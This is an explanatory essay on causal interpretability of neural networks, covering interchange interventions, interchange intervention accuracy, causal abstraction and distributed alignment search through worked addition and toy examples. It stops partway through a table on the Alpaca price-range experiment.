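# Learning the correspondence and learning the feature space in causal interpretability of neural networks

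## How is a neural network matched to a hypothesised algorithm?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers (the weights) set by training. Causal interpretability research tries to explain a trained network by proposing a simple algorithm for its task, then testing whether the network carries out that algorithm by experimenting on the numbers it computes along the way (the activations). Anyone with the weights can compute and alter every activation, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an account given in weights and activations leaves a person with no grasp of the principles at work. An algorithm with a few named steps could explain those principles, provided the network follows that algorithm and doesn't merely produce the same answers.

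### The network and the algorithm

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the type used in current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for each token position. Each entry in the vector is a neuron. An experimenter intervenes at a site, which is specified by a layer, a token position and, where relevant, a component of the layer. A common choice of component is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

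On the other side stands the high-level causal model, which is the hypothesised algorithm written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, include two-digit addition done the way children learn it. Call the ones digits of the two numbers $x_1$ and $y_1$ and the tens digits $x_{10}$ and $y_{10}$. The rules are:

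- carry = 1 if $x_1 + y_1 \geq 10$, and 0 otherwise
- last digit of the answer = the remainder of $x_1 + y_1$ after division by 10
- leading part of the answer = $x_{10} + y_{10}$ + carry

For 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1, the last digit is 2, the leading part is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the ones digits sum to 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. Their text sets the carry to 1 when the ones digits sum to "greater than 10", which is evidently a slip, since 5 + 5 also carries.

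A network can get both sums right with nothing inside it that corresponds to a carry. It might have memorised a table. *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) shows the same difficulty in another task, deciding whether a number lies between two bounds, for which four different causal models all give the correct answers. Algorithms like these give the same answers, but they can behave differently when someone changes an intermediate step.

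### Swapping the carry

The standard form of tampering is the interchange intervention. It uses a base input, which the model processes, and a source input, from which the experimenter copies a value. For example, the base could be 17+25 and the source 30+47.

We can easily do the operation on the algorithm by hand. The carry is 0 on the source, so we run the algorithm on 17+25 with the carry held at 0. The last digit is still 2, but the leading part is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer drops from 42 to 32. The experiment depends on this sum being wrong in a specific, predictable way.

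To do the same to the network, the experimenter needs a guess about where the carry is: a site, say the residual stream at the second number's token in some middle layer, and a set of coordinates of the hidden vector there, which researchers call features. (Which coordinates to describe the vector in, and which of them to pick for the carry, are two separate problems; for the moment take both as settled.) Then:

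1. Run the network on "30+47=" and record the values of the chosen features.
2. Run it on "17+25=" as far as the site, overwrite those features with the recorded values, and leave the rest of the vector alone.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the answer.

The network must output 32 for this pair to count as a match. An output of 42 means that overwriting the numbers made no difference, either because the carry is not stored there or because later layers get it from somewhere else. An output of 77 suggests that the features held the source's entire answer. If the network outputs 37, the intervention probably copied the last digit along with the carry, which means the experimenter picked too many features or the wrong ones.

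Feature values are copied from a real input, rather than set to arbitrary numbers, for two reasons. Mueller and colleagues give the usual one, that the features then only take values the network really produces. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that nobody knows in advance which numbers in a hidden vector would mean "carry = 0". But the algorithm has a carry of 0 on 30+47, so under the hypothesis, the values the features take on that input must mean "carry = 0".

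### Why reading the carry out is not enough

A test that takes less work is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input, here the carry, from a hidden vector. But a probe might get the carry right 99% of the time from the vector at the second number's token even if the network doesn't compute the carry there. The vector may hold both ones digits in some form, and since these determine the carry, a flexible enough probe can compute it from them even if the network never does. And if the network does compute a carry at that site, later layers may never use it.

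*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role. An interchange intervention on such information would leave the answer at 42, because no later computation uses the overwritten numbers. The main argument for intervening is that a probe shows only that a vector correlates with a property, while the swap tests whether the network's answer depends on the vector in the way the algorithm predicts.

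### Scoring many swaps

Write $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's answer on base $b$ when variable $X$ has the value it takes on source $s$, and $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's answer on $b$ when the features $\Pi$ have the values they take on $s$. Over a set $D$ of base and source pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big]$$

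where the bracket is worth 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. In words, IIA is the share of pairs on which the matched swaps give the same answer. If every source is identical to its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

One success contributes little to this score and is weak evidence by itself, partly because many pairs are easy to pass. Two sums drawn at random have the same carry about half the time, and swapping the carry then leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged. Mueller and colleagues discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so a swap that does nothing passes on these pairs. To counter this, they fill half of their addition set with pairs on which the answer must change, such as base 17+75 with source 11+71. But the algorithm's answer after this swap is 82, which is also the source's answer, so a swap that copied the whole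 answer instead of just the carry would also pass. Both mistakes would fail with base 17+25 and source 30+47, where the correct answer after the swap is 32, the base's answer is 42 and the source's is 77.

It can miss differences between the network and the algorithm. Suppose the features record only whether the first number's ones digit is 5 or more, and the network uses this as one of several rough cues for carrying. The cue is yes for 17 and no for 30, so the network's answer might well fall to 32, matching the algorithm's. With 38+41 as the source, the carry is 0 because 8 + 1 = 9, so the algorithm's answer is again 32. But the cue stays at yes and the network's answer stays at 42, so only this second pair exposes the difference.

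Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to compute (A and B) or C, where each letter stands for a comparison between tokens that is true half the time. They then looked for the final answer at an intermediate site and found features with an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps worked, the group where swaps worked well consisted mostly of inputs on which "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer is simply C, so features that track only C can be mistaken for the answer. If the three comparisons are independent, features that encoded only C would score 0.81 on random pairs, close to the measured value. The features are therefore more plausibly a very good match for C than a fairly good match for the final answer.

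Swapping a single variable can also leave it unclear which algorithm the network follows. An alternative to the school method works out the last digit of the answer first, then carries if that digit is smaller than $x_1$. In 17+25, the last digit is 2, which is less than 7, so it carries. This method gives the right carry for every sum, and setting the carry to 0 in 17+25 yields 32, as it does in the school method. A score of 100% on carry swaps therefore wouldn't show which of the two the network follows. To tell them apart, one would have to swap the last digit instead. If the source's 7 replaces the 2, the school method gives 47, while the alternative gives 37 because 7 is not less than 7 and so there is no carry.

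*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under intervention, so the model's variables, rules and causal graph never enter the score. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) bases a procedure on the same observation. The procedure starts with 64 candidate models, repeatedly runs the least resource-intensive intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong answer. Six interventions left only the correct candidate, though the guarantee holds only if one of the 64 matches the network.

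### Causal abstraction

All these swaps are meant to test for causal abstraction. Informally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it is a simplified but accurate account of how the network works, meaning that interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm.

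The version in common use is constructive abstraction. Take the network's low-level variables, which may be neurons or may be features in some other coordinates. Divide them into groups that do not overlap, one group for each high-level variable, with a remainder that the algorithm ignores. For each group there is a rule that turns the numbers in the group into a value of its high-level variable, so each high-level variable's value comes from its own group and no other. In the example one group holds the features for the carry, others hold the input digits and the output, and nearly everything else in the network goes into the remainder. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper, the requirement is

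$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under a low-level intervention $i$, "Solve" gives the values of all variables once the model has run, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention.

The grouping does not have to follow the network's wiring, which makes large simplifications possible. In a transformer, the carry's features may depend on nearly everything earlier in the prompt, including the tens digits, even though the algorithm has no arrow from the tens digits to the carry. This is consistent as long as any trace of the tens digits in those features has no effect on the answer when someone swaps the features.

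The equation must hold for every intervention in its scope. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires agreement for all base and source inputs, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires it for every input and every low-level intervention. In a very small case, researchers can check them all. Geiger and colleagues in 2025 built a network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation (both equal, or both unequal). Three shapes in four places give 81 possible inputs. There are therefore 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both, each from its own source. The equation holds in every case because they chose the weights to make it hold.

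Nobody tests every pair of base and source inputs for a language model. Even for numbers below 100, there are 10,000 sums and therefore 100 million pairs, before any variation in wording, whereas the benchmark's public test set for addition has 1,000 examples. Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so IIA is used as a graded substitute, measuring how often the network and the algorithm agree on the tested pairs. A network can score 100% and still disagree with the algorithm on untested pairs or on variables that nobody swapped. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The benchmark's methods found only weak evidence of a carry variable in the two language models tested, which could mean that the models add in some other way or that the methods used the wrong coordinates.

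How far a match should extend beyond the tested range depends on what the match is for. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that it is hard to see what a causal explanation of one precisely delimited behaviour of one network could offer beyond this kind of abstraction. But when people say a child has an algorithm for addition, they expect it to work on sums the child has never seen, and a network's agreement with an algorithm on two-digit sums doesn't show what the network does with three-digit sums. A perfect IIA score is also weaker evidence when the experimenter has more freedom to choose the coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), the same network reached perfect IIA with each of two different algorithms once the coordinates could be non-linear functions of the hidden vector.

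## What is being learned: the correspondence, the feature space, or both?

In the carry swap, we assumed that the experimenter knew where to intervene and which numbers to overwrite. This involves choosing three things: a site (where to intervene), a featurizer (a function that converts the hidden vector to new coordinates and back), and an index set (the list of features that stand for the variable). The site and index set make up the correspondence, and a correspondence plus a featurizer is an alignment. Methods differ mostly in which of the three they fit to data.

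### The parts of an alignment

Write $h$ for the hidden vector at the site, a list of $d$ numbers, $F$ for the featurizer, and $\Pi_X$ for the index set of variable $X$. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden vectors on the base and source inputs. The swap builds a new list of features $f$ and converts it back:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} F(h_s)_i & \text{if } i \in \Pi_X \\ F(h_b)_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad h' = F^{-1}(f)$$

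The network then continues from $h'$ instead of $h_b$. If $F$ leaves the vector unchanged, the features are the neurons, and the intervention overwrites their values directly.

$F$ has to be invertible so that converting $h_b$ and converting it back without a swap returns exactly $h_b$. Any change in the output then comes from the swap. Geiger and colleagues treat the network before and after such a conversion as two equivalent descriptions of one causal system. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a hidden vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary, are only approximately invertible because they never reconstruct the vector perfectly.

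Whatever $F$ is, $h' = h_s$ if $\Pi_X$ contains every feature, and $h' = h_b$ if it contains none. So the feature space matters only when the experimenter swaps part of the vector, which they must do whenever the site holds both the variable and something else they want to leave unchanged.

The site can vary with the input or span several layers. In a multiple-choice question, the token with the correct letter moves as the length of the question changes, so Mueller and colleagues let the site depend on the input. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) lets a match draw on several layers. In one run, the match for the position of the correct answer used five of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

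The inputs determine the rule that turns feature values into a value of the variable, as they did for the carry, so the rule is not a fourth choice. If two inputs produce identical feature values but the algorithm gives the variable different values on them, no such rule exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

### A case where no choice of neurons works

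Suppose a network has two input variables, $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, and its task is to decide whether they are equal. Its hidden vector has two neurons, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$. Later layers recover $a$ as $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $b$ as $(h_1 - h_2)/2$, then compare them.

Suppose the base input is $(a, b) = (1, 1)$, so $h = (2, 0)$, and the source input is $(-1, -1)$, so $h = (-2, 0)$. The aim is to replace only the base's $a$ with the source's. The algorithm then has $a = -1$ and $b = 1$ and outputs "unequal", although it outputs "equal" on both original inputs.

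With two neurons there are only four index sets to try, and all of them fail. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and describe the same vector by

$$r_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,a, \qquad r_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}} = -\sqrt{2}\,b$$

The base becomes $(\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$ and the source $(-\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$. Copying $r_1$ from the source gives $(-\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$, and rotating back gives $h = (0, -2)$.

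| What is swapped | $h$ after the swap | $a$ | $b$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, or $h_2$ | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | equal |
| $h_1$, or both neurons | (−2, 0) | −1 | −1 | equal |
| $r_1$ | (0, −2) | −1 | 1 | unequal |

Even an exhaustive search over correspondences would not have found $a$ among the neurons. The network does represent $a$ separately, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

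On other pairs, a swap in the wrong coordinates can also create a hidden vector that no input produces. If the base is still $(1, 1)$ and the source is $(1, -1)$, whose hidden vector is $(0, 2)$, swapping $h_2$ gives $(2, 2)$, which later layers would decode as $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. The two components occur separately on real inputs but never together, so training did not determine what the network does with this vector. In the rotated coordinates, every combination of values that $r_1$ and $r_2$ take on real inputs also occurs on some real input.

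Tilts smaller than 45 degrees can also matter. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, are stored in a pair of neurons tilted by 20 degrees. A later step undoes the tilt and outputs 1 if the variables sum to exactly 2, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ on the base input, and we copy the first neuron from a source input where both are 1. The sum should be 2 but is about 2.2, so the network outputs 0 where the algorithm outputs 1. If the network instead tested whether the sum exceeded 1.5, it would output 1, matching the algorithm. The effect of using the wrong coordinates therefore depends partly on how much error the later layers tolerate, and a search over neurons can score fairly well without finding the right features.

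### What each method fixes and what it fits

| Method | Site | Featurizer | Index set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search with the full vector | tried one by one | fixed: the neurons | fixed: every feature |
| DBM on neurons | tried one by one | fixed: the neurons | fitted: a yes-or-no mask |
| PCA or an SAE, then DBM | tried one by one | fitted to hidden vectors, without the high-level causal model | fitted: a yes-or-no mask |
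| DAS | tried one by one | fitted: a rotation trained with the high-level causal model | fixed: $k$ coordinates named in advance |
| Optimal-transport matching (PLOT) | fitted: candidates compared jointly | fixed before matching: neurons or principal components | fitted: weights over candidate groups of features |

Desiderata-based masking (DBM) trains the mask so that swapping the selected features acts like swapping the variable. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes towards the directions in which the hidden vectors vary most. Optimal-transport matching compares how swapping each variable and each candidate group of features changes the output, then pairs variables with groups that have similar effects.

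The row for distributed alignment search (DAS) looks odd, because a method for matching variables to features leaves the index set fixed. In the toy case, one could announce before any training that the first rotated coordinate will be $a$. Training then turns the axes until the first one lies along $h_1 + h_2$. Had one announced the second coordinate instead, training could have reached the same pair of axes in the other order. The same goes for any rotation and any $k$ of its coordinates: reorder the coordinates so that those $k$ come first, and the swap is unchanged. Searching over index sets as well would add nothing. (Strictly, reordering can turn a rotation into a mirror image of one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that the published code for DAS optimises over all orthogonal matrices, which include the mirror images, and that this makes no difference to what the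 method can express.)

With neurons, the axes are fixed, so finding the right ones requires a search. In its experiments on untransformed vectors, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* adds neurons to each variable's set one at a time, choosing those that most improve the match. For learned coordinates, it keeps the sets fixed.

So at a given site, DAS learns the features and their assignment together, but researchers must still choose the site and the number of coordinates to swap, $k$. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, using questions like "what month is six months after August?" They tried every $k$ from 1 to 8 for months and weekdays, and from 1 to 16 for hours and ordinary sums, and the largest $k$ usually did best. Chang and colleagues studied a small network that compares two pairs of objects. For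 each variable, they trained DAS at all 48 combinations of three layers and sixteen values of $k$, then selected the combination that did best on separate pairs.

The choice of site can matter more than the learned rotation. Feucht and colleagues swapped the starting month with more than 95% success in the vector that enters one block of layer 18, but accuracy was about 80 points lower immediately after that block. They trained DAS separately at each site, so the drop did not come from reusing a rotation learned at the other one. By their account, the block has by then started to combine the month with the number of months to add.

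### How much freedom each search has

Feucht and colleagues write the DAS swap in a form that shows what the method can and can't determine:

$$h' = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

$R$ is a $d \times k$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. $R^{\top}$ gives the vector's coordinates along those columns, and $R$ converts a change in the coordinates back into a change in the vector. The two matrices appear only as the product $RR^{\top}$, which stays the same if we replace the columns with any other $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. DAS therefore finds a subspace, and when $k$ is 8, the eight individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. A mask over principal components or SAE features instead selects particular features that a person can examine one at a time.

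We can count the free parameters in the choice of a $k$-dimensional subspace. The first direction has $d$ entries but must have length 1, which leaves $d - 1$ free parameters. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves $d - 2$, and so on, for a total of $dk - k(k+1)/2$. Rotating the directions within their subspace doesn't change the subspace, so we subtract the $k(k-1)/2$ parameters that describe such rotations, which leaves $k(d-k)$ continuous parameters. Choosing $k$ features from a fixed list of $n$ instead gives a finite number of options, $\binom{n}{k}$.

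The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has dimension $d = 2304$. With $k = 1$, there are 2304 neurons to choose from, so 11 or 12 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. A direction has 2303 continuous parameters, and the signs of its entries alone, ignoring an overall flip, distinguish $2^{2303}$ cases, or about $10^{693}$.

In one run on multiple-choice questions, Chang and colleagues selected a 32-dimensional DAS subspace of this model for the position of the correct answer. Such a subspace has 32 × 2272 = 72,704 parameters. By comparison, there are about $10^{72}$ ways to pick 32 neurons, so about 240 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. The number of parameters for a subspace peaks at about 1.3 million when $k$ is half of $d$, and drops to zero when $k = d$, since swapping the whole vector leaves nothing to choose.

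Masks are not always a small search either. DBM doesn't have to fix the number of features in advance, and 2304 neurons have $2^{2304}$ subsets. Still, each subset of neurons corresponds to one of the subspaces that DAS could reach, and so does each subset of principal components. On the training pairs, then, the best subspace of a given size at a given site can never match the algorithm worse than the best mask of that size over neurons or principal components. (Optimisation may of course fail to find it, and the argument doesn't extend to SAE features, which are not perpendicular directions.)

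That guarantee does not cover new pairs. The multiple-choice dataset in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has 260 questions, far fewer than the number of parameters in a 32-dimensional subspace. With so many parameters, a high score on the training pairs would mean little, so the evidence has to come from the score on held-out pairs.

### One word for several things

Papers on these methods use "alignment" and "correspondence" for different parts of the same object. In the toy case, the featurizer is the 45-degree rotation and the correspondence is the assignment of $a$ to $r_1$ at that layer. Papers also use other names for the featurizer and the correspondence.

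Geiger and colleagues use "alignment" for the assignment, meaning the grouping and translation rules of constructive abstraction. They treat the rotation as a "bijective translation" of the network that comes before the alignment and is not part of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* instead uses "alignment map" for the rotation, which sets the coordinates. The assignment of $a$ to $r_1$ there belongs to a "partition" that the experimenter fixes beforehand.

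This makes the name "distributed alignment search" (DAS) confusing. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, DAS trains the translation and holds the grouping fixed, but it produces a new alignment. Mueller and colleagues class DAS as a supervised featurizer, which describes what the training changes, while the name describes what the experimenter gets at the end. Both descriptions are accurate, and they conflict only if one assumes that each method must learn either features or a correspondence, but not both.

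Chang and colleagues divide things differently again. Their "site" includes the coordinates as well as the place, so $r_1$ at a given layer is one site and the whole layer is another. They say their method separates the search for correspondences from "optional subspace learning", for which they use DAS. But when they run DAS after matching, the matching has chosen only the layer, or the time step in a recurrent network. DAS then determines which coordinates within that layer belong to the variable, and this is also part of the correspondence as defined above.

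### What the choice of feature space assumes

To restrict the search to some family of featurizers is to assume something about how networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* distinguishes three such assumptions, each looser than the one before:

- The privileged bases hypothesis holds that neurons are special axes along which a network encodes information. A search over neurons relies on it.
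- The linear representation hypothesis holds that information lies in linear subspaces, of which single neurons are a special case. DAS with a rotation relies on it.
- The non-linear representation hypothesis allows information to lie in arbitrary curved subspaces. To look for those, the paper uses a reversible residual network, a small neural network that is invertible by construction.

The evidence for privileged neurons is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with individual neurons. Much more research builds on the linear hypothesis, including methods that erase a concept from a network by removing a subspace. But networks compute non-linear functions, so we can't assume in advance that they store everything linearly, and several studies have reported concepts that don't seem to be stored that way.

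After a small change to the toy case, no rotation lets us swap $a$ alone. Let $h_1 = b$ and $h_2 = ab$, so that later layers recover $a$ by multiplying the two neurons. The base $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ gives $h = (1, 1)$, and the source $(a, b) = (-1, -1)$ gives $h = (-1, 1)$. Swapping $a$ alone should produce $h = (1, -1)$. If we swap along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, $h_2$ becomes $1 - \sin 2\theta$, which is never negative, so no direction works. Swapping the whole vector gives $(-1, 1)$, which is also wrong. A non-linear featurizer with features $h_1 h_2$ and $h_1$ works, and we can convert these back to $h$ whenever $h_1$ isn't zero. The base has feature values $(1, 1)$ and the source has $(-1, -1)$. Copying the first feature from the source to the base gives $(-1, 1)$, which converts back to $h = (1, -1)$.

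Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build any of these assumptions into the theory. They argue that rotations should be enough if the linear hypothesis is right, and that some cases will need non-linear featurizers if it is wrong. They treat the usefulness of a given set of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* disputes this last point, arguing that with no limit on the featurizer, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm, so an experiment can refute very little unless one first assumes something about the encoding.

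The best assumption may also differ between parts of one network. Feucht and colleagues found the starting month and the number of months to add in learned subspaces of Llama's residual stream. But in the layer-18 block that combines them, they traced the addition to 28 individual neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. A plausible reason for the difference is that this block applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what it computes. Other parts of the network read the residual stream through weight matrices, which could largely absorb a rotation, so there is less reason to expect the stream's individual neurons to mean anything.

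## How is a feature space learned from the hypothesised algorithm?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its rotation on the algorithm's predictions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced the method to replace brute-force search over groups of neurons.

### Training the rotation

For a single variable $X$, the procedure is:

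1. Freeze the network and the algorithm, so that neither changes during training.
2. Choose a site, whose hidden vector $h$ has $d$ entries, and the number $k$ of coordinates that will stand for $X$.
3. Set up an orthogonal matrix $Q$, whose $d$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The rotated coordinates are $Q^{\top}h$.
4. Draw a base $b$ and a source $s$, swap $X$ in the algorithm, and keep its answer as the training label.
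5. Make the matching swap in the network, on the first $k$ rotated coordinates.
6. Measure how far the network's output is from the label, change $Q$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with new pairs.

For base 17+25 and source 30+47, the label for the carry swap is 32. In the notation used for IIA, with $\Pi$ now standing for the first $k$ rotated coordinates, the loss is

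$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b),\; \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the algorithm's answer. The pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives "32" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. Only the first $k$ columns of $Q$ affect the swap, so Mueller and colleagues train only those. With several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source, and any remaining coordinates keep their base values.

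The two-neuron network with $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$ shows why training uses this loss instead of IIA. In two dimensions, a rotation is specified by a single angle. Suppose the later layers multiply the recovered $a$ and $b$ to get a score $p$, and output "equal" with probability $1/(1+e^{-p})$. The base is again $(1, 1)$ and the source $(-1, -1)$, so swapping $a$ should give "unequal". If the swapped coordinate lies at angle $\theta$ to the $h_1$ axis, the score after the swap is $\cos 4\theta$, and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{\cos 4\theta})$.

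| Angle | Score | Loss | Does the pair count as a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.31 | no |
| 15° | 0.5 | 0.97 | no |
| 30° | −0.5 | 0.47 | yes |
| 45° | −1 | 0.31 | yes |

The loss keeps falling until the angle is correct, whereas the match switches from no to yes at 22.5° and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent can't optimise the match directly. The slope of the loss is also zero at exactly 0°, so on this pair a search that started on the neuron axes would never leave them. This is one reason to train from several random starts, and the DAS paper reports the best of three.

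This pair also doesn't distinguish $a$ from $b$. An angle of 135°, the direction of $b$, gives the same loss of 0.31, because changing either variable makes $a$ and $b$ unequal. Adding the source $(-1, 1)$ distinguishes them, because copying $a$ from it changes the answer but copying $b$ does not. The training pairs therefore determine which variable the coordinates match.

### What the experimenter still chooses

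The site and $k$ stay fixed during a training run, so Feucht, Chang and their colleagues did many runs. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fixes $k$ at 1 to avoid searching over it, but still trains a direction for every layer and every position in its sentence templates.

DAS can rank hypothesised algorithms but can't propose them, so researchers must also supply the algorithm, along with a way to generate pairs on which its variables differ. *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), Stanford NLP's web page on a later version of the method, concedes that this is unrealistic for many applications, because nobody knows the algorithm in advance.

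### Comparing pairs of objects

The first experiment in the DAS paper used a three-layer network that takes four objects, $w, x, y, z$, and computes whether the two pairs are both equal or both unequal: $(w = x) = (y = z)$. Each object is a random vector, and the network was always correct on vectors that were not in its training data. The main hypothesis has two intermediate variables, one for whether $w = x$ and one for whether $y = z$. The researchers also tested a model with only the first of these variables, and one whose only variable is the identity of $w$.

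In a first layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the two relations together, with eight coordinates for each. Those two blocks fill the whole layer, but two coordinates each were enough for an IIA of 0.97. IIA for the identity of the first object never exceeded 0.52, and guessing gives about 0.50. In the second layer, IIA for the two relations fell to between 0.51 and 0.67, so even in this small network, how well DAS worked depended on which layer it searched.

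Rounding a learned rotation to the nearest assignment of single neurons gave the best score for neurons, 0.73. The brute-force search, which tried only runs of neighbouring neurons, missed this better set and reached only 0.60.

These scores come from the pairs used in training. Overfitting is a small concern for this network, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 free parameters and the training set had 640,000 pairs.

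### A perfect match that contained two words

The second experiment uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. In this dataset the two sentences differ by one word. If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, so the premise entails the hypothesis. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. People who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments".

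The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. It outputs the word relation, reversed if there is a negation. The network was BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned until it got every held-out example right. The site was the vector of the special token that BERT uses for its final classification. The table gives the best IIA over three subspace sizes.

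| What the subspace should hold | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word entailment and negation, in separate blocks | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Word entailment alone | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one of the words | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Identity of one of the words, searched for inside the entailment subspace | not reported | 0.98 | not reported |

The last row suggests that by layer 9 BERT has not computed and stored whether one word entails the other, despite the perfect scores there. To get this row, the researchers froze the rotation learned for the entailment subspace and trained a second rotation inside that subspace. They used the same loss, but took the labels from the model whose variable is a word. Half of the subspace was enough to swap one word without the other.

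Suppose the base compares "dog" with "mammal" and the source compares "Airedale" with "terrier", so that the first word entails the second in both. If the subspace held only whether the entailment holds, its value would be "yes" for both inputs, and no swap inside it could change the answer. If it holds the two words, copying only the half with the hypothesis's word from the source leaves BERT comparing "dog" with "terrier". Not every dog is a terrier, so the answer should change. On pairs built to test this, BERT's answers matched the word model's 97 to 98% of the time.

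Swapping the whole subspace could not have shown this. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the network gives the answer that the entailment model predicts on every pair. The algorithm is still a valid abstraction of BERT, because the rule that translates feature values into a high-level value is allowed to take a pair of words and return "entails". But it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had computed the relation by layer 9. A probe has the same weakness when it computes a carry from the digits, though in that case the probe does the computing, and here the network's later layers do.

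In one way, the word result is better supported than the match it corrects. Choosing a 64-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional vector involves 45,056 parameters. Training used 10,000 pairs, so a high score on those pairs is not very surprising. The paper plots scores on new pairs separately. Choosing 32 dimensions inside those 64 involves 1,024 parameters, and the word model still scored 0.97.

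The researchers ran the same check on the network that compares objects. Inside the subspace for the left-hand relation, the identity of the first object scored 0.50 to 0.51, and they concluded that this network does encode the relation itself. I put less weight on this check than on the one in BERT, because DAS had already failed to find the first object anywhere in the layer, which made the result almost certain.

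### Learning how many coordinates to swap

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, moved the choice of $k$ from search into training. With a vector of 1,024 entries, ordinary DAS would in principle need a run for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024. Their method, Boundless DAS, trains a boundary $b$ together with the rotation and swaps the coordinates that come before it. A sharp boundary would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so during training the swap is partial. For a block that starts at the first coordinate, coordinate $i$ takes roughly the share

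$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b - i)/\beta}}$$

of its value from the source and the rest from the base. With $b = 300$ and $\beta = 50$, coordinate 250 is 73% source and coordinate 350 is 27% source. If more of the source at the edge would lower the loss, the gradient pushes $b$ up. Over the course of training, $\beta$ falls from 50 to 0.1, which sharpens the edge, and for evaluation the researchers round every share to 0 or 1.

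They applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following model of 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and asks for "yes" if the amount lies in the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these right. Four algorithms would solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
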